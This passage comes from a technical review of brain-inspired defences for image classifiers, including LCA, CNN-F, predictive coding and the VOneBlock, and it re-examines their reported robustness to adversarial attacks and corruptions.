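An attacker who backpropagates through only the last step misses the effect of the competition. At the image (1, 0.3), this gives a gradient for unit 1 of (0.5, 0), which has the same direction as in an ordinary layer and is zero for the second pixel. Backpropagating through two steps gives (0.59, −0.12), which has the correct signs, and the full sum over all steps gives (1, −1.33).

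Once the units have settled, there is a shorter way. The active units then satisfy a linear equation, and their response to the image is

da/dx = (SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀ

where S contains only the filters of the active units. This is implicit differentiation applied to LCA, and it is exact as long as the set of active units stays the same. It misses units just below the threshold. In the original example, unit 2 is silent and contributes nothing to the gradient, although raising the second pixel by slightly more than 0.033 would activate it. A single-step attack can easily miss such a unit, but PGD can discover it on the way.

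The formula also suggests why competition can make a network more vulnerable. When both units in the example are active, a perturbation can change the code by up to 2.24 times the perturbation's length, compared with 1.34 times for an ordinary layer. If the filters overlapped by 0.98 instead of 0.8, these factors would be 7.1 and 1.4. Telling two nearly identical filters apart requires amplifying the small difference between their responses, and an attacker can create such a difference by perturbing the input.

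### Settling on a different minimum

Sofer and colleagues analyse the same problem in general form. They study algorithms that minimise an objective containing the input x. LCA, for example, minimises ½‖x − As‖² plus a penalty on s, where A is a fixed matrix and s is the solution. An attack replaces x with x + δ, which moves the minimum, so the algorithm converges correctly to the solution of a different problem.

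For the version without a penalty, and with more input values than unknowns, Sofer and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far an attacker can move the solution. The bound grows with the largest singular value of (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, the same expression that governs LCA's active units. Running the algorithm longer does not remove the vulnerability, because the bound applies to the exact minimum. Their experiments show the vulnerability in signal-processing problems, such as recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, but do not test image classifiers.

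An earlier analysis by Romano and Aberdam (2018) seems to contradict this result, but the two are compatible. It compares two ways of computing a sparse code in each layer of a network. One filters the input and applies a threshold once, much like an ordinary layer, and the other minimises an objective like E. The second is more robust to adversarial attacks, both in the analysis and in experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, the guarantee of robustness depends on how sparse the image's representation is. If only a few dissimilar filters are active, the stretching factor stays close to one, whereas several similar active filters can make it large. A sparse code can therefore be stable for a particular image and others close to it, but an attacker can look for images where the guarantee does not hold.

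Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, use this dependence. They change the balance between sparsity and reconstruction in their networks' sparse-coding layers after training to gain robustness to corruptions and adversarial perturbations. In the two-unit example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 keeps unit 2 silent until the second pixel reaches 0.1 instead of 0.033, but it also reduces unit 1's response from 0.9 to 0.7. Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *LCANets++*, object that the approach requires knowing the exact attack beforehand. A λ tuned to one attack strength is not guaranteed to protect against another.

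### An LCA front end on top of adversarial training

Teti and colleagues propose LCA as a plug-in front end. They report that it made adversarially trained networks, which were already robust, significantly more robust to both corruptions and attacks. The experiments with adversarially trained residual networks used CIFAR-10.

Such a combination could work, since the iterative algorithms of Sofer and colleagues became less sensitive to attacks when they were unrolled and trained adversarially. But none of the five similar additions that Croce and colleagues re-examined made an already robust classifier more robust. An inaccurate gradient through the LCA layer would also bias the comparison, because it would weaken attacks on the network with that layer but not on the plain network. A convincing comparison would use AutoAttack on both networks, unroll LCA until it converges, and also test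 the LCA network on perturbations transferred from the plain network.

### More layers of competition

Dibbo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on LCANets, tested whether using several LCA layers would work after a single layer had failed. They converted recordings of the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop" into a table of sound features before the attack. They compared a network with two ordinary convolutional layers, an LCANet with LCA in the first layer, and an LCANet++ with LCA in both.

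| Test | Ordinary network | LCANet | LCANet++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.6% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Random noise, 0.03 | 86.3% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Transfer attack, 0.03 | 86.4% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 43.9% | 26.1% | 67.9% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 38.2% | 2.8% | 58.8% |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 1.7% | 6.2% | 41.4% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 56.7% |

The transfer attack used a surrogate trained on the target's outputs. Its perturbations did no more damage than random noise, even to the ordinary network, so the high accuracies in that row are evidence of a weak attack. PGD with full access reduced the LCANet to 2.8% accuracy at a third of that budget, while the ordinary network kept 38.2% despite its lower clean accuracy. In this test, a single layer of competition made the network considerably less robust.

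Dibbo and colleagues present LCANet++ as more robust than both other networks, but its results show two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. At a budget of 0.03, single-step FGSM lowers accuracy by 15 points more than PGD does, so PGD missed adversarial inputs for at least 15% of the recordings. Tripling the budget from 0.01 to 0.03 also lowers accuracy under PGD by only about two points, whereas the ordinary network loses nearly all its remaining accuracy. The likely cause is that two successive thresholds, with λ set high to make the codes very sparse, leave many units silent and without a gradient. BPDA or a gradient-free search could test this explanation. Until then, 41.4% is the best available upper bound on the accuracy of LCANet++ under attack at 0.03, and the true figure may be much lower.

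### Sparse codes without recurrence

A front end can produce a sparse code without competition over time by filtering the image once and keeping only the strongest responses. In an early white-box test, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) used a small network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The front end kept 3.5% of each image's coefficients. An iterative attack reduced accuracy to 7.36% without the front end and 74.38% with it. The most damaging attack reduced accuracy with the front end to 61.04%. However, distinguishing two handwritten digits is an easy problem.

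*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) makes the filters sparse instead, so that each one depends on only a few pixels. It compares classifiers that use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising images with a few numbers, with classifiers that use a sparse version of PCA. Under white-box L2 attacks on a two-category version of CIFAR, the sparse version kept high accuracy well beyond the attack strength at which the ordinary one began to fail. The sparse version had only a slight advantage under Square, an attack that uses no gradients.

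Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, provide the most thorough test, on all ten CIFAR-10 categories. Their front end processes the image in five steps:

1. Cut the image into small patches and multiply each by a large set of filters learned from clean images.
2. Keep the T strongest responses in each patch, with T = 15 in the main results, and set the others to zero.
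3. Set any remaining response to zero if it is below a threshold.
4. Replace each surviving response with its sign, times a constant for that filter.
5. Pass the result through a small decoder network, which restores the image's original dimensions, and then to a residual network.

The threshold in step 3 follows from the attack budget. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to ε, a filter's response can change by at most ε times the sum of the filter's absolute weights, and the threshold is larger than this amount. An attack can therefore switch a response on or off, but it cannot turn a surviving positive response into a negative one. Step 4 ensures that smaller changes in a surviving response have no effect.

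Steps 2 to 4 also block ordinary gradients, so Bakiskan and colleagues used BPDA with a smooth approximation of the jumps. They let the gradient pass through the 30 strongest responses instead of 15, which gives the attack information about responses it could switch on. The main white-box attacks took 40 steps from each of 100 random starting points. Neither the residual network nor the front end was trained on adversarial images. The L1 budget in the table limits the total size of all changes.

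| Network | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | CW loss, 8/255 | L2 budget 0.6 | L1 budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.66% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.41% | 43.27% | 42.03% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
| TRADES | 75.17% | 45.79% | 42.87% | 51.35% | 21.15% |
| Sparse front end | 85.45% | 37.33% | 37.35% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

Under whichever of the two attacks at 8/255 is more damaging to each network, the front end's accuracy is 4.7 points below that of adversarial training and 5.5 below that of TRADES, but its clean accuracy is higher. It is also more accurate than both under the L2 and L1 budgets, which the adversarially trained networks had not been trained for. An accuracy of 37% without adversarial training would be remarkable by the standard for CIFAR-10, and the attack was much better adapted to the defence than most in this field.

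The attack could find still more adversarial images with more starting points. Bakiskan and colleagues found that the number of starting points mattered most. In a version that kept only the strongest response per patch, accuracy was 44.79% with ten starting points and 34.89% with a hundred. With one starting point and 1,000 steps, it was 59.91%. This dependence on where the attack starts suggests a jagged loss surface, on which each run of PGD soon gets stuck.

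Bakiskan and colleagues also used a black-box attack that uses only the predicted category. It needed an average L2 change of 3.04 to fool the sparse network, compared with 0.88 for the adversarially trained one. But the white-box attack had reduced the sparse network's accuracy to 60.47% with changes of at most 0.6, so the larger distance may partly reflect the black-box attack's failure to find smaller changes that work. Croce and Hein's results on another network that keeps only its most active units are a reason for caution, because Square lowered that network's accuracy more than either gradient-based attack did.

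## Feedback that reconstructs the image

LCA reconstructs an image from the activity of one layer. Networks with top-down feedback apply the same idea across many layers. The higher layers estimate what the image shows and use that estimate to generate the activity that the lower layers should have. Where this differs from the actual activity, the network adjusts one or both and makes a new estimate. These repeated adjustments are meant to reduce the influence of forged features.

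### CNN-F step by step

*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) introduced CNN-F, the best-known classifier of this type. It contains a generative model that runs the classifier's filters in reverse, from category to image. A category alone does not determine an image, so the model also uses switches. These record which units were active and, where a pooling layer kept only the largest value in a small region, the position of that value.

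Huang and colleagues call an image's features, its category and its switches self-consistent if each is the most probable one given the other two. CNN-F looks for such a state as follows:

1. A few convolutional layers turn the image into features h₀.
2. The remaining layers compute a score for each category from these features, and the network records the switches.
3. The generative pass starts from the scores and works downwards. At each layer, it computes g(lower) = Wᵀ ∗ (z ⊙ g(higher)), where z holds the switches, ⊙ multiplies element by element and Wᵀ applies the layer's filters in reverse. The result is a set of generated features g.
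4. The features move a fraction η of the way towards the generated ones: hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + η(g − hₜ). Activity in the higher layers moves towards its generated counterpart in the same way.
5. The network computes new scores from the updated features, and the cycle repeats.

The generative pass uses the scores of all categories, so a close runner-up also shapes the generated features.

After the first pass, feedback also controls the activation function. If the feedback to a unit is positive or zero, the function sets negative sums to zero as usual. If the feedback is negative, the function first flips the sign of the sum. A unit with a sum of −0.4 therefore has an activity of 0 when its feedback is 0.1, and 0.4 when its feedback is −0.1. Pooling layers also switch from the largest value to the smallest when the feedback is negative.

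Huang and colleagues prove that a classifier with these functions computes the category probabilities of the generative model. The proof assumes that all categories are equally likely, that the generated features always have the same overall length, and that a normalising constant is the same for every category. It does not establish a limit on how far a small change in the image can shift those probabilities.

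CNN-F receives the image only once, at the start, which could let it discard a perturbation. But the published CIFAR-10 version runs for two iterations and gives generated features a weight of only η = 0.1 in each, so the original features still make up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the input to the last pass. The other 19% comes from generated features, which depend on scores and switches that the attacker has also influenced.

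### Attacking the first or the last output

CNN-F produces category scores on every pass, and Huang and colleagues attacked the scores from two passes. One attack used the gradient of the first output, which involves no feedback. The other, which they call end-to-end, used the gradient of the last output, carried back through the whole loop. This second gradient was an approximation because the activation function jumps when the feedback changes sign.

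They first trained a small CNN-F on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The CNN-F was more accurate than an ordinary network under both FGSM and 40-step PGD, and its lead grew with the attack budget. Training with more iterations helped, and a network trained with five iterations corrected some of its early mistakes in later iterations.

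Huang and colleagues reported the attack on the first output in their main results because it did more damage than the end-to-end attack. Choosing the stronger attack was correct, but neither one tests the feedback properly. The first pass is an ordinary feedforward network, so an attack on its output is in effect a transfer attack on the later passes. The later passes predictably recover some of the images, because the attack was not optimized to fool those passes. The end-to-end attack was, so it should have been stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute its weakness to the approximated gradient and the depth of the unrolled network.

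The other results combine CNN-F with adversarial training. The Fashion-MNIST experiment used a larger network with one feedback iteration and an attack budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. The ordinary network kept 77.09% accuracy under PGD. Under the most damaging attack, CNN-F kept 78.34% using its last output and 79.55% using the average of its outputs.

The gain was larger on CIFAR-10. The next table gives accuracies at 8/255 for a residual network with and without feedback, both adversarially trained with seven-step PGD. The SPSA attack uses the network's scores, not its gradients. The ordinary network has only one output, so the table repeats its figures.

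| Attack | Ordinary network | CNN-F, last output | CNN-F, average of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD on the first output | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD, end-to-end | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the first output | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA, end-to-end | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Transfer from the ordinary network | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |

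Huang and colleagues included SPSA and the transfer attack to guard against gradient masking. Neither reduced accuracy more than PGD did, and they took the lowest accuracy in each column as the result. By that measure, feedback raised accuracy by more than six points.

The SPSA rows nevertheless suggest that PGD missed many adversarial examples. For the version that answers from its last output, aiming SPSA at that output instead of the first one lowered accuracy by another 17 points. PGD should have benefited as well, but its result hardly changed, probably because it depended on approximated gradients through the loop, whereas SPSA needs only scores.

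SPSA is also normally the weaker attack. PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 24 points more than SPSA did, but it reduced accuracy at CNN-F's last output by only two points more. If accurate gradients gave PGD the same 24-point advantage at that output, CNN-F's accuracy would fall to about 27%, compared with 42% for the ordinary network under PGD. This is a rough extrapolation, but CNN-F is 15 points less accurate than the ordinary network even under end-to-end SPSA.

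In one variant of CNN-F, the averaged output was 68.76% accurate under end-to-end PGD but only 44.60% accurate under PGD on the first output. Huang and colleagues suggest that users may prefer such a variant if attackers can't see the intermediate outputs. A white-box attacker can see them, so 44.60% is the relevant figure. It could still be too high, because each number in the table comes from a single attack. Counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, as AutoAttack does, could only lower the accuracy.

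It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from feedback. CNN-F's adversarial training included a loss on clean images and a loss that pulls the features generated from an attacked image towards those of the clean one. A feedforward network could be trained with a similar loss on its own features. One NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted draft of *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) asked for feedforward baselines with comparable losses. Another asked whether the baseline had the same normalisation step as CNN-F, and a third asked whether an attack could be designed specifically for CNN-F.

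### What a restored image proves

Huang and colleagues also plotted how feedback moved perturbed Fashion-MNIST images across the boundary between categories and back towards the originals. Maps of the regions that influenced the answer changed as the network corrected a wrong first answer. CNN-F also turned blurred and noisy images into cleaner ones. They conclude that generative feedback is one way the network restores perturbed images. One NeurIPS reviewer found these experiments very difficult to interpret and asked for a falsifiable version.

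Feedback restores the image towards the class the network currently predicts, even if an attack has made that prediction wrong. Suppose one feature h separates shirts from coats, with positive values meaning "shirt". The generated feature is +1 for a predicted shirt and −1 for a predicted coat, and each update moves h a tenth of the way towards it. A clean shirt has h = 0.3. If an attack lowers this to 0.1, feedback raises it to 0.19 and continues towards a perfect shirt. But if the attack lowers it to −0.1, feedback moves it to −0.19 and continues towards a perfect coat. Feedback cleans up the image in both cases, but in the second it also reinforces the mistake.

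CNN-F can recover from a wrong first guess because its switches and the scores of other categories preserve some evidence for the right one. An end-to-end attacker can choose a perturbation that changes this evidence too. The restored images show that later passes remove some perturbations aimed at the first pass. Showing that feedback defeats an attacker who expects it would require optimising the perturbations against the last output, with gradients that work. Defense-GAN and PixelDefend also cleaned up images convincingly, but Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images for both.

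### An independent test of CNN-F

In the independent attack tests by Machiraju and colleagues, CNN-F kept up with adversarial training only at small budgets.

They also tested CNN-F on common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and concluded from the results that feedback plays a large role in robustness. The table compares CNN-F with its base network, trained normally or adversarially at 4/255.

| Corruption | Base network | Adversarially trained | CNN-F |
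|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | 67.53% | 76.87% | 77.93% |
| Fog | 80.06% | 62.33% | 89.51% |
| Low contrast | 59.85% | 47.4% | 90.13% |
| Gaussian noise | 42.77% | 81.36% | 56.74% |
| Glass blur | 44.35% | 78.72% | 51.03% |

CNN-F has the highest average, but largely because it does so well on fog and low contrast. Machiraju and colleagues attribute this to its ability to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. They also removed fine detail from images and found that the brain-inspired networks relied on a mix of coarse and medium-sized detail, whereas adversarially trained ones relied more on coarse detail.

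The contrast result may have a simpler explanation. Huang and colleagues divide the activity in a layer by its overall length to satisfy the assumptions of their proof. This normalization largely cancels a uniform drop in contrast, with or without feedback. Machiraju and colleagues did not compare CNN-F with a version whose feedback was switched off, so their test can't separate the effect of normalization from that of feedback.

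The CNN-F in the corruption tests classified 91.7% of brightened images correctly, more than the adversarially trained CNN-F does on clean images, so it must have been trained without attacks. Its results therefore do not show whether the 48.90% in the earlier table would hold under a stronger attack.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory of the brain in which each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below, and the errors in these predictions correct the higher level. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential model of this in 1999. *Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) presents a software package that adds predictive feedback of this kind to existing classifiers, and applies it to VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two standard networks already trained on ImageNet.

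The image first passes through the network as usual. After that, each block of layers n updates its activity eₙ at every time step:

eₙ(t+1) = β · Wₙeₙ₋₁(t+1) + λ · dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ) · eₙ(t) − α · ∇Rₙ₋₁(t)

The four terms do different jobs:

- The feedforward term, with weight β, is the block's ordinary response to the block below. For simplicity, Wₙ stands for all the operations in the block.
- The feedback term, with weight λ, pulls the activity towards dₙ, the prediction from the block above.
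- The memory term keeps part of the previous activity.
- The error-correction term, with weight α, changes the activity so that it predicts the block below more accurately. Rₙ₋₁ is the mean squared error of that prediction, and ∇Rₙ₋₁ is its gradient with respect to eₙ.

Rao and Ballard's model has no separate feedforward term. Choksi and colleagues added one and, by default, gave it the largest weight (β = 0.8), compared with 0.1 for feedback (λ) and 0.01 for error correction (α). If a unit has a feedforward response of 1.0, a prediction from above of 0.4 and a previous activity of 0.9, its new activity before error correction is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.93. Because the image stays fixed, any perturbation in it re-enters through the feedforward term at every step.

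Choksi and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only the feedback weights, without labels, to reconstruct each block's activity on clean images. At step 0 the network is identical to the original classifier, which allows a controlled comparison.

They describe the updates as a projection towards the kind of image seen in training, similar to what purifiers do. The evidence comes from images with Gaussian noise, and the change is small. With strong noise, 15 steps reduced the error of the reconstructed image by about 6% in VGG16 and by less than 1% in EfficientNetB0. Accuracy on these images rose from 5.59% to 7.05% in VGG16 and from 17.03% to 23.59% in EfficientNetB0.

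For the attacks, they selected 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly at every time step. This avoids counting ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, but it also hides the accuracy lost through feedback. EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images fell from 77.29% to 75.35% over the 15 steps. Each attack targeted a particular wrong category, which stayed the same for each image at all time steps. Two of the attacks, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), follow gradients. They are similar, but PGD has a random start and BIM starts from the original image. A third, HopSkipJump, needs only the predicted category, and they used it on 100 images with EfficientNetB0.

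On average, attacks succeeded less often at later time steps, though the trend reversed at some budgets. Choksi and colleagues say that attacks needed slightly larger perturbations and that the networks are still far from the best defences. The HopSkipJump result is useful evidence against gradient masking because that attack uses no gradients, but it comes from only 100 images.

These attacks were computed on the recurrent network rather than transferred from the original classifier, but it is unclear how many time steps the gradients were propagated back through. An exact attack is awkward because the error-correction term is itself a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate a gradient. PyTorch, the library behind Predify, does this only when that option is turned on. An attack that skips this step treats the correction as a constant.

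Choksi and colleagues also re-examined an earlier predictive coding classifier by Haiguang Wen and colleagues. The recurrent version had seemed much more accurate than the feedforward baseline on clean CIFAR-100 images. Better training raised the baseline from about 60% to 70%, and an extra normalisation step brought it level with the recurrent network. Evidently, a weak baseline can make feedback look useful even without an attack. Prediction errors in the recurrent network also grew over time instead of shrinking.

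### Which part of the feedback helps

Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) used nearly the same update equation to test its terms separately in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, a preprint later published in *Neural Networks*. For the attacks, they used a network with three convolutional layers that classified CIFAR-10 images. They unrolled it for ten time steps and attacked it with targeted L-infinity PGD and BIM, so these were white-box attacks on the recurrent network itself. They used the same ten steps for the feedforward version to keep the depth equal.

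Robustness here means the median perturbation needed to fool the network. The comparison included four kinds of network:

| Network | Feedforward weight | Feedback weight | Error correction | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Baseline |
| With error correction | 1 | 0 | 1 or 2 | Similar to baseline |
| With feedback | 0.33 or 0.3 | 0.33 or 0.5 | 0 | Higher |
| With both | 0.3 | 0.33 or 0.5 | 1 | Slightly lower than with feedback alone |

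Feedback helped, but error correction did not. Alamia and colleagues suggest that prediction errors emphasise the perturbation because the feedback, trained only on clean images, can't account for it.

When Alamia and colleagues used training on noisy images to set the weights of feedback and error correction, both weights increased as the noise became stronger. Error correction was therefore useful against noise but not against attacks, even in the same small network.

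The feedback networks also responded less strongly to the image itself than the baseline did. With equal weights of one third, a unit's activity settles at half its feedforward response plus half the prediction from above. This weaker direct response may explain part of the gain in robustness. Both attacks follow gradients through the loop, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful check. Like the LCA distances, these results cannot be compared with adversarial training at 8/255.

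### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation is a method for training networks whose connections run in both directions. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, argue that the feedback should make such networks robust. Leaving pooling aside, each layer in their network updates its state as follows:

sₙ(t+1) = wₙ ∗ sₙ₋₁(t) + wₙ₊₁ᵀ ∗ sₙ₊₁(t)

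The first term comes from the layer below, and the second comes from the layer above through the same filters in reverse. The image stays fixed while the other layers settle into a steady state. Unlike in CNN-F and Predify, no loss trains the feedback to reconstruct anything.

To learn, the network settles three times, first freely, then with a slight push towards the correct answer and with a push away from it. The difference between the two pushed states determines how each weight changes, so no error has to travel backwards through the layers. Mansingh and colleagues expect small perturbations to disappear as the network settles, because nearby starting points should lead to the same steady state. They leave measuring this to future work.

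Their network had four convolutional layers that settled in this way, followed by an ordinary output layer. The next table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100. The adversarially trained network was trained on L2 attacks, but the attacks in this table have L-infinity budgets.

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 67% | 38% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
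| Vision transformer | 59% | 35% | 15% | 8% | 7% |
| Equilibrium propagation | 64% | 51% | 27% | 10% | 6% |
| Adversarial training | 56% | 57% | 51% | 35% | 26% |

Equilibrium propagation leads the ordinary network by 13 points at an attack strength of 1/255, but has no lead at 8/255. Mansingh and colleagues call its robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, partly because the two averaged 44% and 46% on CIFAR-100 across all attacks and strengths. But at the greatest strength, they were 20 points apart.

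The adversarially trained network seems slightly more accurate under attack at 1/255 than on clean images, which can't happen in a correct evaluation on the same images. On CIFAR-10, the equilibrium network's four AutoAttack accuracies are identical to its accuracies under L2 PGD, even though the attack budgets are unrelated. This is probably a copying error, so the CIFAR-100 figures are more reliable.

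To guard against gradient masking, Mansingh and colleagues computed exact gradients through the settling process. They criticised the tests of Predify and of Alamia and colleagues for covering very few time steps. PGD became stronger as the network ran longer, levelling off after 60 to 70 steps, whereas it should have become weaker if settling had hidden the gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 was 24% under Square and 6% under the full AutoAttack, so the gradient-based attacks succeeded on many images where random search failed.

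One attack, Carlini–Wagner, failed in a suspicious way. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, but balances that size against the attack's success. At its most aggressive setting, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 2% for the ordinary network, but only to 29% for the equilibrium network. Mansingh and colleagues count this as robustness, but an adversarial image always exists when the perturbation is unlimited, so the attack must have stopped too early or followed poor gradients on the images the equilibrium network still classified correctly.

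They also note that perturbations of the equilibrium network look more meaningful to people, but Zhang and colleagues studied a defence with similar pictures and showed that this is unreliable evidence of robustness. The two networks also differed in more than feedback, since the ordinary one had a batch normalisation layer after every convolution. The equilibrium network's lead at small budgets may be real, but attributing it to feedback would require a comparison with a feedforward network without that normalisation.

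### Newer feedback models

Some recent work still does not test adversarial attacks. *Deep Feedback Models* (AISTATS 2026) describes networks that feed high-level activity back over time and include a decay term to make them converge. These networks outperform feedforward ones in the paper's main tests, which involve noise and training with few images. By contrast, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which attributes robustness to a combination of oscillations and predictive learning, uses accuracy under AutoAttack as its main measure.

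## Front ends and training signals taken from the visual system

Another group of designs uses measurements of the visual system rather than copying its lateral and feedback connections. Some place a fixed model of the retina or the primary visual cortex (V1) in front of an ordinary network, and others train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity while it learns to classify images. Most of these networks have no recurrent loop to unroll when computing gradients, but a noisy or unusual front end can still make the attacker's gradient unreliable.

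### A correlation with V1

Dapello and colleagues began by comparing 30 networks trained on ImageNet. They measured how well each network predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images, and attacked each network with very small perturbations. Networks that predicted the neurons better also kept more of their accuracy under attack, with a correlation of 0.85.

The three networks with adversarial training predicted V1 better than the other 27. Without those three, the correlation was 0.73. Adversarial training uses no brain data, so robustness may produce the resemblance to V1 instead of resulting from it. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* supports this direction of causation. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compares many networks on several robustness benchmarks and finds that only robustness to attacks predicted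 how well a network matched neural responses to naturalistic images. Testing whether making a network more like V1 also makes it robust required building such a network.

### The VOneBlock

Dapello and colleagues replaced the first layers of standard networks with a model of V1 called the VOneBlock. It processes an image in four steps:

1. A bank of Gabor filters, which are small striped patches that fade out towards their edges, responds to stripes and edges of particular widths and orientations. The filters' properties come from distributions measured in V1, and training never changes them.
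2. Half of the 512 channels act as simple cells, which set negative responses to zero. The other half act as complex cells, which combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If these respond with 0.6 and 0.8, their combined strength is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. If the stripes in the image shift so that the responses become 1 and 0, the combined strength is still 1.
3. Each unit adds random noise with a variance equal to its activity, because the spike counts of real neurons vary in about this way.
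4. A trained layer compresses the 512 channels, and the rest of the standard network takes over.

The block scales its activity so that the average response to an image is 0.324 spikes, the level measured in V1 over 25 milliseconds. At that level, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324 = 0.57, which is larger than the response. The noise stays on during both training and use.

The standard networks were ResNet50, AlexNet and CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual stream. Without the VOneBlock, all three fell nearly to chance accuracy under the stronger attacks, so recurrence gave CORnet-S little protection. Adding the block raised all three networks' accuracy under attack.

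### The attack and its budgets

The attack was PGD with gradients carried through the VOneBlock to the pixels. For a unit with mean activity m, the noisy output is m + √m · z, where z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Holding z fixed while differentiating gives the slope

1 + z / (2√m)

This slope has the wrong sign in about 13% of single runs at m = 0.324 and about 29% at the resting level of 0.073. Dapello and colleagues used expectation over transformation, averaging the gradient over ten runs before every PGD step. Averaging ten slopes reduces the error rate to almost zero at m = 0.324 and to about 4% at the resting level.

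They also checked that the attack grew stronger with more PGD steps and larger budgets, and that accuracy eventually reached 0%. These results make severe gradient masking unlikely, although ten runs may be too few for such a noisy network.

The main limitation is that the budgets are far smaller than those used to train robust ImageNet networks. Dapello and colleagues chose small budgets to bring out differences between networks without adversarial training.

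| Norm | Smaller test budget | Larger test budget | Budgets in adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1/1020 | 1/255 | 4/255 and 8/255 |
| L2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 3 |
| L1 | 40 | 160 | – |

The larger L-infinity budget is a quarter of the smallest one in the last column, and the smaller budget is a sixteenth of it.

### Taking the headline gains apart

The published gains of 18% and 3% combine results on attacks and corruptions, which the table reports separately. The attack score is an average over norms and budgets. "Noise training" refers to a method that trains on noisy and artificially textured images.

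| Network | Clean | Attacks | Corruptions | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% |
| Noise training | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% | 34.9% |
| ResNet50 with VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% |

Compared with the ordinary network, the VOneBlock adds almost 35 points under attack and about one point on corrupted images. The headline figure of 18 points is the average of these two gains, so it understates the gain under these weak attacks. Compared with adversarial training, the VOneBlock is 1.2 points worse under attack and 7.7 points better on corrupted images, so its three-point lead in the average comes entirely from the corrupted images.

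The near-tie under attack also depends on the small attack budgets. The VOneBlock network starts with over nine points more clean accuracy but loses about 29% of it to the attacks, while the adversarially trained network loses 16%. The advantage in clean accuracy matters less as the budget grows, which is consistent with the VOneBlock network's 25-point deficit at 1/255 in the separate L-infinity results.

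### How much depends on the noise

Dapello and colleagues removed or changed one part of the VOneBlock at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Attacks | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn uniformly, not as in V1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| No filters for fine stripes | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| No filters for broad stripes | −1.6 | +0.1 |
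| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +2.6 |

Without noise, accuracy under attack is 20.5%, only about four points above the ordinary ResNet50. The biological detail in the filters matters much less than the noise. Drawing the filters' properties from uniform distributions made no measurable difference under attack, although it made the block a poorer model of V1.

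Noisy gradients explain at most part of the VOneBlock's gain under attack. In another test, Dapello and colleagues trained the network with noise but switched the noise off during the attack and classification. The network kept more than half of its gain. Without noise, a network gives the same gradient on every run, so random gradients cannot explain the gain that remained. Training with noise seems to have taught the later layers to rely on features that small perturbations affect less. Adding the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet50 gave less than half of the full improvement on the combined benchmark, so the filters contribute too.

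The ablation also weakens the original argument from V1. Networks with and without noise predict V1 responses about equally well, yet they differ by 30 points under attack. As Dapello and colleagues acknowledge, how well a network predicts V1 responses does not determine its robustness.

Later tests were less favourable to the VOneBlock. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that it is "only slightly robust under standard attack settings" and that none of its components works by itself. It also did worse than adversarial training at 4/255 and 8/255 in the APGD tests by Machiraju and colleagues. The VOneBlock is robust at budgets around 1/1020, but there is no evidence that it remains competitive at the larger budgets for which people train robust networks.

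### Adding the retina and the surround

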